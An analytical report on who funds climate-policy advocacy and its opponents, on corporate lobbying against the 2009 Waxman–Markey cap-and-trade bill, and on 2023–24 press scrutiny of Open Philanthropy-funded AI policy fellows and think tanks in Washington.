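Farrell concluded that corporate funding influenced what the organisations wrote. The pattern also fits a simpler explanation, that companies funded groups whose writing they already liked. Probably both happened. Coan and colleagues tried to link particular donors to particular claims, but matching their documents to Brulle's funding data left only 14 observations, too few to settle the matter. Jacques and Dunlap read 108 books that reject climate science and found hostility to environmentalism throughout, along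 with distrust of any science that studies the harm industry does. This suggests that many of the writers believed what they wrote and that money helped to publicise it.

In a later study, *The growth of climate change misinformation in US philanthropy*, Farrell (2019) searched two decades of publications, events and board lists from the Philanthropy Roundtable, a moderately right-leaning association of donors, for names from the climate network. The network's people appeared 30 times in 1997 and about 160 times in a year less than a decade later. Organisations that had received money from ExxonMobil or the Koch family foundations averaged about 95 appearances a year, against fewer than 10 for the others. An appearance may be only a passing mention in a magazine, and five organisations account for 70% of them, so the counts show familiarity but are weak evidence of gifts. More direct evidence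 comes from a 1998 cover story in the Roundtable's magazine, which argued that conservative foundations were trailing liberal ones in influencing climate science and called for more money to produce contrary evidence. The article is a slight hint that some donors were reacting to other donors.

### Counting the money

Brulle published the most extensive early estimate of the network's income in 2014. He listed 118 US organisations that he judged to be part of the countermovement and, according to Drexel University's *Not Just the Koch Brothers*, combined their tax filings with a database of foundation grants. He had usable data for 91 of them, and their combined income averaged just over $900 million a year. Identifiable foundations supplied about $64 million of that. According to EXEL Magazine's *Who's Funding the Climate Change Debate*, the final sample included 140 foundations, which made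 5,299 grants worth $558 million between 2003 and 2010.

The $900 million was the total income of groups that mostly worked on many subjects, and Brulle did not try to separate out climate. Newspapers nevertheless turned it into a claim that conservative groups spent up to $1 billion a year fighting climate action. The gap between $64 million and $900 million is not all hidden money either, since the 91 groups included trade associations such as the American Petroleum Institute, which normally get their income from members' dues.

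Brulle, Hall and colleagues (2021), in *Obstructing action*, partly answered these objections. They narrowed 508 candidate organisations to 128 charities and 501(c)(4) advocacy nonprofits. They left out trade associations, so their totals can't be compared with the 2014 ones. Contributions to the 128 rose from $357 million in 2003 to $808 million in 2018, averaging $616 million a year.

The Climate Social Science Network's *Obstructing action* (2021), a summary of the study, gives the growth rate as 3.4% a year, but the study's first and last totals imply about 5.6%. At 3.4% a year, the initial $357 million would have grown to only about $590 million by 2018. The summary probably adjusts the growth rate for inflation but not the dollar totals, since US consumer prices rose by about 2% a year over the period and removing that from 5.6% leaves very close to 3.4%. Comparing the network's growth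 with that of climate philanthropy requires treating inflation the same way in both series.

To estimate how much of the money went to climate, Brulle and colleagues collected over 615,000 documents from the organisations' websites. They used a topic model to find the share of each group's documents that dealt mainly with climate or energy, then multiplied that share by the group's spending in the same year. The total averaged about $36 million a year and peaked at $57 million in 2012. Climate spending then fell, though total contributions did not.

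The $36 million estimate is a far better guide to what think tanks spent opposing climate policy than $616 million or $900 million, although the method has obvious weaknesses. A page on a website may cost almost nothing, while a private briefing for a senator's staff can cost a good deal and leave no document behind. The topic model also counts writing about energy that may have little to do with climate. Large general-purpose groups such as the Heritage Foundation and the Cato Institute accounted for much of the $36 million. About 60% came from the biggest fifth of organisations, although only about 8% of their documents dealt with climate or energy. Most of the groups that worked only on climate or energy were mid-sized.

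Jacques and Dunlap, writing in November 2025, still cite Brulle's figure of over $7 billion in income from 2003 to 2010 as evidence that the network had ample resources. The figure is correct, but it includes all the money the 91 organisations received, for any purpose.

### Donors who cannot be traced

Brulle and colleagues traced $2.65 billion of the $9.77 billion in contributions to 49,354 grants from 3,787 foundations. The remaining 74% came from sources not named in tax records. The top 1% of grantmakers gave 67% of the grant money, and seven organisations received half of it. The Scaife, Bradley and Koch family foundations were among the largest givers throughout.

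Some of the traceable money came through donor-advised funds, so its original source is also unknown. DonorsTrust and Donors Capital Fund, which both grew out of the Philanthropy Roundtable, supplied 13.7% of all foundation grants to the network from 2003 to 2018, and donor-advised funds as a group had reached 18% by the final year. Adding the two funds' grants to the unidentified contributions brings the untraceable share to about 78%.

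"Untraceable" covers several kinds of donor, and Brulle and colleagues accept that some of the 74% could be small gifts from ordinary supporters. They did not calculate the same share for environmental groups, so it isn't clear how unusual the figure is. They also found no strong correlation between the unidentified share of a group's income and how much it wrote about climate. If donors had hidden mainly because they were funding climate denial, groups that concentrated on climate should have had a larger share of anonymous money. It seems more likely that conservative donors tend to give privately, whether or not the money goes to climate work.

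The secrecy frustrates the network's critics. In 2016 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat, held up a book disputing the scientific consensus on climate change, which the Heartland Institute had sent to thousands of schoolteachers, and asked who had paid for it. Brulle and colleagues mention his question at the start of their article and say at the end that they still cannot answer it.

### Which side had more money

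Critics of Brulle say that he counted only one side's money. The Institute for Energy Research's *Big Green, Inc* (2019) makes this case with figures from the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates nonprofits. The Center put environmental groups' income in 2010 at $3.70 billion and that of conservative think tanks at $1.51 billion. By 2014 the figures were $4.59 billion and $1.73 billion. The Institute concludes that environmentalists are the stronger side, although they present themselves as the underdog.

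Neither side of this argument is neutral. Brulle and colleagues list the Institute among the organisations in the countermovement, and Brulle is research director of the Climate Social Science Network, which also funded his history of the Global Climate Coalition. The Center's comparison has the same fault that critics found in Brulle's, because both of its totals cover everything the groups do, which for an environmental group may include buying forests or protecting birds.

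The Institute quotes a 2011 study by Matthew Nisbet that counted only spending on climate and energy and found a smaller gap. It estimated that in 2009 national environmental groups spent about $394 million, while conservative think tanks, advocacy groups and industry associations spent about $259 million. The environmental side therefore had roughly one and a half times as much money, compared with nearly two and a half times on the Center's count for 2010. Nisbet's total for the opposing side is far above Brulle's $36 million a year, apparently mainly because it includes industry associations. The two camps' estimates for think tanks alone are similar. James Taylor of the Heartland Institute, a think tank that rejects mainstream climate science, calculated that only about $46 million of the think tanks' money went to opposing climate action, which is between Brulle and colleagues' average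 and their peak.

The Institute's database has the same problem. It lists more than $4.2 billion in environmental grants from 14 foundations, mostly between 2008 and 2016, and classes $1.7 billion of that as climate research and advocacy. The larger total includes an $80 million grant from the Hewlett Foundation to ClimateWorks in 2014 for cutting emissions around the world, little of which can have had much to do with American legislation. The Institute also compares think tanks' incomes with the $100 billion that Citigroup has committed to climate action, but a bank's financing commitments are not advocacy spending.

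Spending on lobbying shows the opposite pattern. Farrell cites a count by Brulle in which interests opposed to climate legislation outspent environmental groups on lobbying by ten to one between 2000 and 2016, with a total above $2 billion. The Institute accepts that fossil-fuel companies and their associations out-lobbied environmentalists by about three to one, but it objects, with some justification, to counting all corporate lobbying as opposition. Gas companies gain when coal loses, utilities with nuclear plants may welcome a carbon price, and BP, Shell and Exxon have said that they support a carbon tax. To work out which side a company was on, researchers have to look at a particular bill, as some have done for the failed climate bill of 2009.

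Environmental nonprofits had more money than those on the other side, while industry had more lobbyists. Brulle and colleagues argue that conservative money had more effect per dollar because donors committed it for longer. Following a strategy pioneered by the Olin Foundation, conservative foundations funded institutions, public intellectuals and communications over many years. Progressive foundations tended to fund separate research projects and short campaigns, which left their grantees only loosely connected. This part of the argument rests on earlier scholarship, since Brulle and colleagues did not study progressive grants. If it is right, a donor who judged the opposition by its budget would have underestimated its influence.

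## What opposing money did to the US climate bill of 2009

The Waxman–Markey bill is the best-documented case of American companies lobbying over a climate bill. Henry Waxman and Edward Markey, two House Democrats, wrote it as the American Clean Energy and Security Act of 2009. It passed the House that June, the first climate bill to pass either chamber, but died in the Senate a year later. US lobbyists have to report what they spend, so economists could work out how much companies spent on the bill and estimate how much the money changed its chances of passing.

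The bill would have cut US emissions to 17% below their 2005 level by 2020 and 83% below by 2050, according to the economist Kyle Meng in *Political lobbying and climate policy*. Its main tool was cap and trade. The government would limit total emissions, issue permits that added up to the limit, and let companies buy and sell them. A company that could cut its emissions cheaply would do so and sell its spare permits to one that could not. The government can auction permits or give them away. A free permit is worth money because its owner can sell it, so who gains and who loses from the law depends heavily on who gets the free permits.

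### The coalition behind the bill

In *Naming the Problem*, the Harvard political scientist Theda Skocpol (2013) traces the foundations' part in the campaign back to *Design to Win*, a 2007 report that several of them had commissioned. The report made a cap on carbon in the United States and Europe a priority. It found that philanthropists were giving only about $200 million a year to the most important climate work and recommended another $600 million. Foundations then committed more than $1.1 billion over five years to ClimateWorks, which they created to distribute the money.

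Little of this money went directly to the bill. Nisbet's *Climate Shift* (2011) examined 1,248 grants worth $368 million that nine of these foundations made between 2008 and 2010. Only about a tenth, $39 million, supported cap-and-trade policies. The records were incomplete, and Nisbet thought the nine had probably given more than $560 million in all. The foundations' influence came partly from coordination. Nisbet (2018) argues that they gave their grantees a common roadmap, which joined organisations that otherwise had little to do with each other.

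The campaign's centre was the US Climate Action Partnership, or USCAP, which launched publicly in January 2007. It brought together more than two dozen chief executives and the heads of large environmental groups such as the Environmental Defense Fund and the Natural Resources Defense Council. Member organisations paid $100,000 a year and negotiated a detailed plan for a cap-and-trade law, which they published in January 2009. They expected business support to win Republican votes. Congress had used a similar system against acid rain in 1990 with support from both parties, and the Republican senator John McCain had co-sponsored cap-and-trade bills in 2003 and 2005.

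The House passed Waxman–Markey by 219 votes to 212. Eight Republicans voted for it and 44 Democrats voted against it, many of them from states that depended on coal or oil. In the Senate, supporters never found the 60 votes they needed to overcome a filibuster, the procedure that lets a minority block a bill. Several compromises failed, and in July 2010 the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, gave up without holding a vote.

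Meng lists the usual explanations for the bill's failure: Democrats lost their 60th Senate seat after Edward Kennedy died, President Obama put health care first, and the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, had appeared. He and Ashwin Rode, an economist at the University of Chicago, wanted to know how much corporate lobbying had also contributed.

### Estimating what the lobbying did

Companies spent over $700 million lobbying on the bill, about 14% of all US lobbying spending in 2009 and 2010. Gabbatiss (2019), in *Lobbying against key US climate regulation 'cost society $60bn', study finds*, reports that no other policy attracted as much between 2000 and 2016. But lobbying records don't show which result a company wanted or how much it had at stake. Companies' public statements are a poor substitute, since a firm may praise a bill to be included in negotiations over it.

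Meng and Rode (2019), in *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy*, used market prices instead. In 2009 and 2010, people could bet on whether the bill would become law, and under standard economic assumptions the price of a bet reflects the chance bettors give the bill. Meng and Rode compared this price with the share prices of listed companies that had lobbied. Suppose the bill's chance rises from 40% to 50% and an oil company's shares fall 0.5% more than the wider stock market would explain. Going from no chance to certain passage is a change ten times as large, so it should cost the company about 5% of its value. Over many price movements, the effects of unrelated company news should average out.

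This method sorted the companies into expected winners, such as General Electric and Pacific Gas and Electric, and expected losers, such as Boeing, Marathon Oil, Ford and Walmart. Yet Nisbet lists Walmart among the large corporations that supported cap and trade. Either the company backed a bill that investors thought would hurt it, or the share-price estimate was wrong. The case shows why the economists distrusted public positions, but it also exposes a weakness in their model, which assumes that each company lobbies for whatever would raise its own value.

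Companies with more at stake spent more on lobbying. According to EPIC, the University of Chicago institute where Rode works, companies that stood to gain from the bill outspent those that stood to lose, but Gabbatiss describes the two sides' spending as comparable. The relationship between stake and spending also differed between the two groups, and Meng and Rode needed a model to interpret the difference. Rode describes it as a standard model of cap and trade placed inside a lobbying contest, which is the same family of models as the contest between advocates and opponents described earlier.

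In simplified form, the inference uses the same rule, that a company stops spending when its last dollar brings in exactly a dollar of expected benefit. In an example where two companies each spend $5 million, one has $500 million to gain from the bill and the other has $250 million to lose. The first company's last million must have raised the bill's chance of passing by about 0.2 percentage points, because 0.2% of $500 million is $1 million. The second company's last million must have lowered that chance by about 0.4 points. The second company had less at stake, so it would have stopped spending earlier if its money had not been more effective.

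Meng and Rode concluded from the real data that the losers' lobbying was more effective than the winners'. emLab's *The social cost of political lobbying around climate policy*, a summary from Meng's research group, adds that for both sides each extra dollar had less effect than the one before. The model put the bill's chance of passing at 55% if nobody had lobbied and 42% with the lobbying that took place. This 13-point drop is the net effect of both sides' lobbying, so the losers' lobbying alone must have lowered the chance by more than 13 points.

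The economists valued the drop using an estimate that the bill would have prevented $467 billion of climate damage worldwide, in 2018 dollars. Thirteen per cent of that is about $60 billion. This figure overstates the net loss to society because it leaves out what companies and households would have paid to cut emissions.

Meng and Rode could not establish why each dollar the losers spent had more effect. They suggest that the losers may have been better at organising together, finding out what the bill would do, or lobbying on related issues at the same time. The Senate's rules probably also made money spent on blocking the bill more effective, because opponents needed to hold 41 senators while supporters had to win 60.

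### How far to trust the 13 points

The study inferred the effect of lobbying from what companies chose to spend, not from observed changes in senators' votes. This works only if companies have a fairly good idea of what their lobbying achieves. If companies that stood to lose from the bill spent heavily out of alarm, the model would overestimate how effective their lobbying was. Companies also lobby on a bill to change its details. A utility that wants more free permits may not care much whether the bill passes, but the model counts its spending as an attempt to affect passage.

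Some of the opposition is also missing. Companies without publicly traded shares are excluded because they have no share price to compare with the betting market. These include Koch Industries, which Nisbet names as one of the bill's leading opponents. The lobbying records omit television advertising and protests against the bill.

Even if the estimate is exactly right, the bill would have had a 45% chance of failing without any lobbying, so the study doesn't show that lobbying caused it to fail.

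The more important limit for a donor is that the 13 points are the difference between all corporate lobbying and none. To measure backlash, researchers would need to know how much less the companies would have spent if the foundations had spent less, which the study was not designed to estimate. Advocacy could still have been well worth the money. If the bill would have had almost no chance without the foundations and their allies, they raised its chance to 42% even after their opponents reacted.

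### Buying off opponents

Meng and Rode also used their model to test changes to the bill. Giving free permits to a company that expects to lose from the bill reduces its loss, and therefore how much it will spend on lobbying. Because opponents' lobbying was more effective than supporters', permits given to opponents improve the bill's chances more than the same permits given to supporters. Total emissions stay the same, since the cap doesn't depend on who receives the permits. This applies the contest model's result that advocates gain as much from shrinking what opponents stand to lose as from raising their own budget.

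The government would pay for this by giving up auction revenue that it could have spent on households or clean energy. Meng and Rode accept that handing permits to polluters could be unpopular and have unintended political consequences. But they argue that the bill would raise no revenue if it failed, so the government might as well give up some of that revenue to weaken the opposition.

Waxman–Markey already gave free permits to some companies under a cutoff rule. *Using a Free Permit Rule to Forecast the Marginal Abatement Cost* (Meng 2016) compared companies just above and just below the cutoff to estimate what the bill would cost them. USCAP's environmental groups had also repeatedly made concessions on free permits during their negotiations. So the proposal is to target free permits better, giving more to effective opponents and fewer to allies.

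Skocpol's account suggests one reason this may work less well in practice. A company could negotiate favourable terms inside USCAP and also belong to a trade association that lobbied against the result. The environmental groups had no similar alternative, because walking away would have ended the coalition, and they conceded more and more. Lawmakers can't easily stop a company that receives free permits from paying dues to groups that oppose the bill.

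### Insider bargaining and a revolt on the right

Skocpol thinks the campaign failed mainly because its leaders misread the Republican Party. She rejects the two excuses she heard most often from environmentalists, that the recession made the bill impossible and that Obama failed to lead. Obama's health care law was as large and contentious as the climate bill, yet it passed in March 2010 during the same recession. The White House also helped round up House votes for the climate bill, months before it made a similar effort for health care.

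She compares how the two campaigns were organised. The foundation Atlantic Philanthropies gave about $27 million to Health Care for America Now, which spent $47 million in two years connecting unions and community groups across the country. These groups pressed their own members of Congress, and kept pressing after the Republican Scott Brown won Kennedy's seat in January 2010 and the health bill nearly collapsed. The climate campaign had no comparable network. Its experts and executives negotiated the bill among themselves, while separate organisations ran advertisements to build general support.

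One of those organisations, Clean Energy Works, spent about $50 million on advertising under the slogan "Better Jobs, Less Pollution, and More Security". Opponents told families that "cap and tax" would cost them up to $3,100 a year. In a May 2009 poll, only 24% of respondents said they understood what cap and trade meant, so many voters probably heard the opponents' version first.

The comparison with health care is useful but doesn't isolate the effect of local organising. Democrats could pass health care without Republicans, and they completed it through a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Dozens of Democrats from coal and oil states opposed the climate bill, so its supporters needed Republican votes to replace theirs. Skocpol acknowledges the difference. A network of local groups might have persuaded more Democrats to support the bill, but it is hard to see how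 it would have won Republican votes in the Senate.

She also claims that the campaign "did much to provoke and mobilize fierce enemies". After the House vote, protesters confronted Democrats at public meetings, and advertisers targeted senators. Tea Party voters and donors then helped to defeat Republicans who had supported cap and trade, such as Mike Castle. Other Republicans changed their positions in response. Fred Upton, a Michigan congressman who wanted to chair the House energy committee, disowned his earlier statements that climate change was a serious problem.

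But much of the opposition predated the campaign for the bill. The League of Conservation Voters scores members of Congress on their environmental votes, and on Skocpol's figures the gap between the two parties' averages grew from 29 points in 1990 to 63.5 in 2000 and 73.5 in 2010. Most of the widening came before USCAP or *Design to Win* existed. The Tea Party started in February 2009 after a television commentator attacked the government's help for struggling mortgage holders, and health care angered its members as much as climate policy did. The bill seems to have given an existing movement another target. The movement's victories then made it politically dangerous for a Republican to support any later climate bill, so the campaign may have made later ones harder even though it did not create the opposition.

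### The dispute over who spent more

Nisbet published *Climate Shift* in April 2011, while environmentalists were still arguing about the defeat. Many of them blamed the Koch brothers and the US Chamber of Commerce for outspending them. Nisbet, a communication scholar at American University, disagreed, citing the totals above of $394 million for environmental groups and $259 million for their opponents. *In cap and trade fight, environmentalists had spending edge over opponents* (2011), the announcement of his report, quoted his view that the environmentalists' campaign may have been "the best financed political cause in history".

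His critics responded within days. Robert Brulle, whose counts of conservative money are cited earlier, had agreed to review the financial chapter but withdrew his name from the report. In Grist's *A leading expert withdraws his name from Climate Shift report* (2011), he says that Nisbet's own data contradict the claim that environmentalists had closed the financial gap, since opponents outspent them by at least four to one on advertising and ten to one on elections. In a revised edition that summer, Nisbet wrote more cautiously that the movement "appears to have narrowed" the gap.

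The revised figures support a better argument against the headline. Only 19% of the environmental groups' climate spending, about $75 million, came through advocacy nonprofits that could lobby without limit. Trade associations can also lobby freely under their own tax category, and about two-thirds of opponents' spending, $173 million, was unrestricted. By that measure, opponents had more than twice as much unrestricted money. Environmental charities could still lobby within legal limits, so the true ratio was probably somewhat closer.

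The lobbying totals caused more confusion. Nisbet found that supporters of cap and trade spent $229 million on lobbying in 2009 and prominent opponents spent $272 million. These sums covered all the organisations' lobbying, and he warned readers not to treat them as spending on the bill. The New Republic's *Has the green movement been a miserable flop?* reports the complaint that he counted BP's entire lobbying budget on the environmental side even though BP did very little for the bill. A *Nature* editorial quoted in Physics Today's *Science and the media* nevertheless described the $229 million as money to lobby for environmental issues.

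Joseph Romm, a climate blogger, reanalysed the figures with Brulle's help in *Opponents of climate bill far outspent environmentalists* (Grist, 2011). Time reported their conclusion as an eight- to tenfold advantage for conservative groups in lobbying and election spending. That errs in the opposite direction, at least for lobbying. Meng and Rode's records, which cover lobbying on this bill alone, show that companies expecting to gain from it spent at least as much as those expecting to lose.

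The conservative Capital Research Center accuses Brulle of hypocrisy, saying he objected to Nisbet counting groups' total spending and then did the same with conservative think tanks. The charge is partly fair, since Brulle's 2014 total did include all the income of the groups it covered. But Nisbet's $394 million was an estimate for climate and energy alone, so the two methods differed.

Skocpol seems about right that Nisbet made mistakes and considerably overstated the reformers' resources, but still showed that the campaign was probably better funded than any earlier legislative effort by environmentalists.

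### Al Gore and the coal industry's fundraising

Skocpol and Nisbet both partly attribute the hostility to climate policy to Al Gore, the former Democratic vice-president. The share of Americans who worried a great deal about global warming rose from 26% in 2004 to 41% in March 2007, after his film *An Inconvenient Truth*. Skocpol argues that opponents saw this growing concern as a danger and reacted. In February 2007, the month the film won two Oscars, Fox News turned to stories that treated climate science as a hoax, and its climate coverage grew from 39 stories in 2006 to 190 in 2007. Republican scepticism rose sharply at about the same time, before the recession.

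Nisbet puts more weight on unemployment, which was at its lowest in a decade when concern peaked. He also blames Gore's habit of mixing climate science with attacks on Republicans. The timing of Fox's change does look like a reaction to Gore, but Fox may have been responding as much to a major United Nations report on climate science that came out the same month.

The coal industry is a clearer example. In 2008 Gore announced that his Alliance for Climate Protection would spend $300 million over three years on a campaign to rival the oil companies' advertising. Nisbet reports that the Coalition for Clean Coal raised more money from its members by pointing to the $100 million a year that Gore's group was expected to spend, and that the coalition's advertising budget reached $31 million in 2009. Gore's Alliance spent only $34 million on advertising that year, about a third of what the coal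 companies had paid to counter.

The money counts as backlash in the strict sense to the extent that members would not otherwise have given it. Nobody knows how much of the $31 million that was. Coal companies already feared a carbon limit, and a trade group asking for money has a reason to make the other side sound rich. But announcing a budget can hurt advocates even if they never spend it, because opponents can start raising money against it the same day.

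## Reporting on effective-altruist money in Washington, 2023 and 2024

Donors who worry about AI became a target through news stories about who was paying for the advice Congress received. On 13 October 2023, Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. ChatGPT was less than a year old, and the Senate had just begun to consider AI laws. People with different grievances have repeated the story since. In 2023 most of them thought the donors were helping the big AI companies. By November 2025 the president's AI adviser was blaming the same donors for turning Americans against AI.

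### What Politico found in October 2023

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, prepares specialists in AI and biotechnology for policy jobs. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, explained the programme in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows train part-time for about ten weeks, talk to host offices until they agree on a match with one, then work there full-time for a year or two. Most earn a base salary of $105,000, and recent graduates earn $70,000. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay people who work in Congress or the federal government, so the host office gets an expert at little cost.

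Bordelon found Horizon fellows working on AI or biosecurity for all three senators leading on AI legislation under Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader. Another fellow, who had come straight from a job at OpenAI, worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for advanced AI. Others worked at the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, on two congressional committees that handle AI, and at think tanks.

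Open Philanthropy incubated the fellowship in 2022 and then made grants to launch Horizon as a separate organisation. Bordelon also listed much larger grants to other recipients:

| Recipient | Year | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2017 | $30 million | AI safety work |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank | 2019 | $55 million | Launch |
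| CSET | 2021 | $42 million | Further funding |
| Horizon's first fellows | 2022 | Nearly $3 million | Salaries and training |
| RAND, a large policy research organisation | April 2023 | $5.5 million | Risks from advanced AI |
| RAND | May 2023 | $10 million | Biosecurity |

The fellowships made the better headline, but CSET received more than thirty times as much.

Nobody disputed the grants or the placements, most of which were already on the funders' and grantees' websites. Bordelon's main new document was an email of 19 April 2023, in which Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, sent a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to several people at the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations set up by eBay's founder. Alstott wrote that he had shared the plan with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed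 the email and explained that the plan was not yet final.

The claim that the fellows were steering legislation is an inference. An Open Philanthropy web page said they would help with "drafting legislation", and photographs showed at least two of them at a closed Senate meeting on AI in September. But Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was working on the licensing plan. Senator Todd Young's office said its fellow worked on biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy. The Senate Commerce Committee's fellow had worked mostly on a semiconductor law. The article doesn't trace any clause in a bill to a Horizon fellow, so "took over Washington" is a large claim for a group this size.

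It is harder to tell whether Open Philanthropy chose people who agreed with it. A recruitment document from August 2022 said the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity and did not expect candidates to hold any particular worldview. Horizon's later fellowship page leaves out that wording, and both organisations deny screening for beliefs about long-term AI risk. Even without screening, a fellowship with that founder and that subject probably attracted many people who already shared the concern.

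### RAND, the Biden order and the first lobbyists

Bordelon wrote about RAND again in mid-December 2023, six weeks after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Bordelon reported that Alstott and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for Section 4, which required companies developing the most powerful models to give the government records of their training and the results of safety tests. A RAND spokesperson said they had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, repeated the main points of the story in a letter to RAND (2024). He added that the order contained all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had made to a Senate panel in September 2023.

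RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had already told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed a major executive action due the following week, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. So the dispute is over how much RAND contributed to the order.

It is much less clear that the donors influenced the content of the order. RAND said its rules prevent funders from affecting its conclusions and that Open Philanthropy's grants had no bearing on its AI recommendations. Matheny had been CSET's founding director, and he and Alstott had both worked on technology in the Biden White House before the 2023 grants. It seems more likely that Open Philanthropy funded people whose views it liked than that the money changed their views. The order also required companies to report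 what they were doing, a much weaker measure than the licences Alstott had proposed in April.

A week after the first Politico story, Matsakis (2023) described three more recently arrived groups in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy was funded through Rethink Priorities, which had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy to study AI governance. Eric Gastfriend said he alone was paying for Americans for Responsible Innovation. The AI Policy Institute had started with money from anonymous donors in technology and finance. Gastfriend and Daniel Colson, the AI Policy Institute's founder, had both helped to organise effective-altruist student groups. Matsakis concluded that the groups belonged to one ideological tradition. Her reporting supports that conclusion better than it supports the idea that one donor directed them all.

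The third Politico story, Bordelon's *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* (February 2024), reported that the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety had registered their first lobbyists in late 2023. Each spent close to $100,000 on lobbying in the last three months of the year. Critics described the effort as a well-funded smokescreen to head off regulation and competition.

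The sums were small by Washington standards. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, reported that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. Their quarterly average of about $17 million was roughly 85 times what the two nonprofits spent between them, though the companies also lobbied on many subjects besides AI. The blogger technoskeptic, in *Once You See the Big Tech Bias*, put the industry's advantage at 200 to one or more and criticised Politico for concentrating on the side with less money.

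### Present harms and future catastrophes

Several of Bordelon's sources thought the donors were drawing attention away from damage AI was already doing. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, cited bias, misinformation, and problems with copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the effective altruists' fears "speculative science fiction". He also argued that Congress has little patience for technology, so advocates may get only one chance at legislation, and if they use it on extinction, there may be no law on discrimination or privacy.

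RAND's spokesperson replied that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside other effects of AI. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, told Politico that the organization funded many AI policy groups that did not particularly share its concerns about catastrophe.

The argument about limited attention is plausible, but Congress's record offers little evidence for or against it. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, from 2024, reported no movement on any bill to regulate AI. To support the argument, critics would need a bill on present harms that lost time or votes to one on catastrophic risk, and Bordelon's article doesn't mention one. Raji's complaint about resources is easier to support. A coalition including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Algorithmic Justice League had held its own briefing in the Capitol that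 September, but she thought the other network was far better funded and better coordinated.

The criticism continued after the news coverage. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) cites the $336 million that Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety research as evidence that fear of extinction affects who gets money. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with 1950s tobacco companies, which spread doubt about proven harms. He argues that AI companies protect themselves by filling the debate with possible future harms.

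### Licences and ties to AI companies

Raji also objected that only a few companies could afford to comply with licensing, which would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Levine disagreed, arguing that rules aimed at the most advanced models would impose costs on rich companies and leave smaller ones alone because their systems were less dangerous.

They may both be right. A licence that applies only above a high threshold costs the leading companies money now and spares a small start-up, but it also makes it harder for that start-up to cross the threshold and compete with them. The effect on competition therefore depends on the threshold and the price of a licence. The two companies Raji thought would benefit also disagreed about the policy. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged Congress to adopt licensing, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it because it "looks like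 picking winners".

The donors had extensive ties to both companies. Altman had led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana, in 2016, a year before Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants, sat on Anthropic's board. Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

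Levine said the OpenAI money was a grant that gave Open Philanthropy no shares, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from his Anthropic investment back into philanthropy. These replies are reasonable evidence against a plan to get rich from regulation, but a conflict of interest remains, because a grantmaker who sincerely wants safer AI can still judge a company too generously when friends and relatives run it.

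The ethics specialists were more concerned with the fellowships. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said congressional fellows should not work on issues where their funder has a policy interest. He described the arrangement as the AI industry placing its own staff in Congress, which is inaccurate because the nonprofit behind the fellowships was started with a foundation's money. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman and past board chair of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked for full disclosure of where the fellows came from. He compared the arrangement to a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign-policy advisers through a foundation that looked independent.

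Horizon told Politico that the fellowship does not pursue particular policy goals and that it does not direct fellows to particular offices. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon refuses money from donors who want to use the fellowship to influence specific policies. An editor's note in the interview lists other supporters, including the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund, but Zwetsloot did not tell Bordelon what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. The Washington Examiner later reported that Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. Horizon had spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent nonprofit, so its original patrons had given it enough to run for several years at that rate.

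### Ordinary scrutiny of a donor

Most of the criticism in October 2023 was not the kind of backlash that affects a donor's return. Raji and Venkatasubramanian had worked on AI's present harms before the story, and they disagreed with effective altruists about which dangers to address. Stretton and Skaggs specialised in government ethics. Venkatasubramanian thought Open Philanthropy's network was using the same methods as one that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had recently built in Washington. Critics who treat the two billionaires' networks alike are probably objecting to billionaires' influence on policy in general.

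The scrutiny was also useful, because voters have a legitimate interest in who pays a senator's adviser, and outsiders could not have learned about Alstott's email from a grants database. Zwetsloot and Levine both pointed out that other organisations, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, pay for congressional fellows. That shows the practice is normal, but it doesn't answer Stretton, whose rule would apply to any funder with a stake in the legislation.

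The articles supplied material for people who wanted to defeat the donors' policies, however. Criticism that began as scrutiny can help later opponents raise money or win over a politician. Finding out whether these articles did so requires tracing how other people used them.

### How the story was reused

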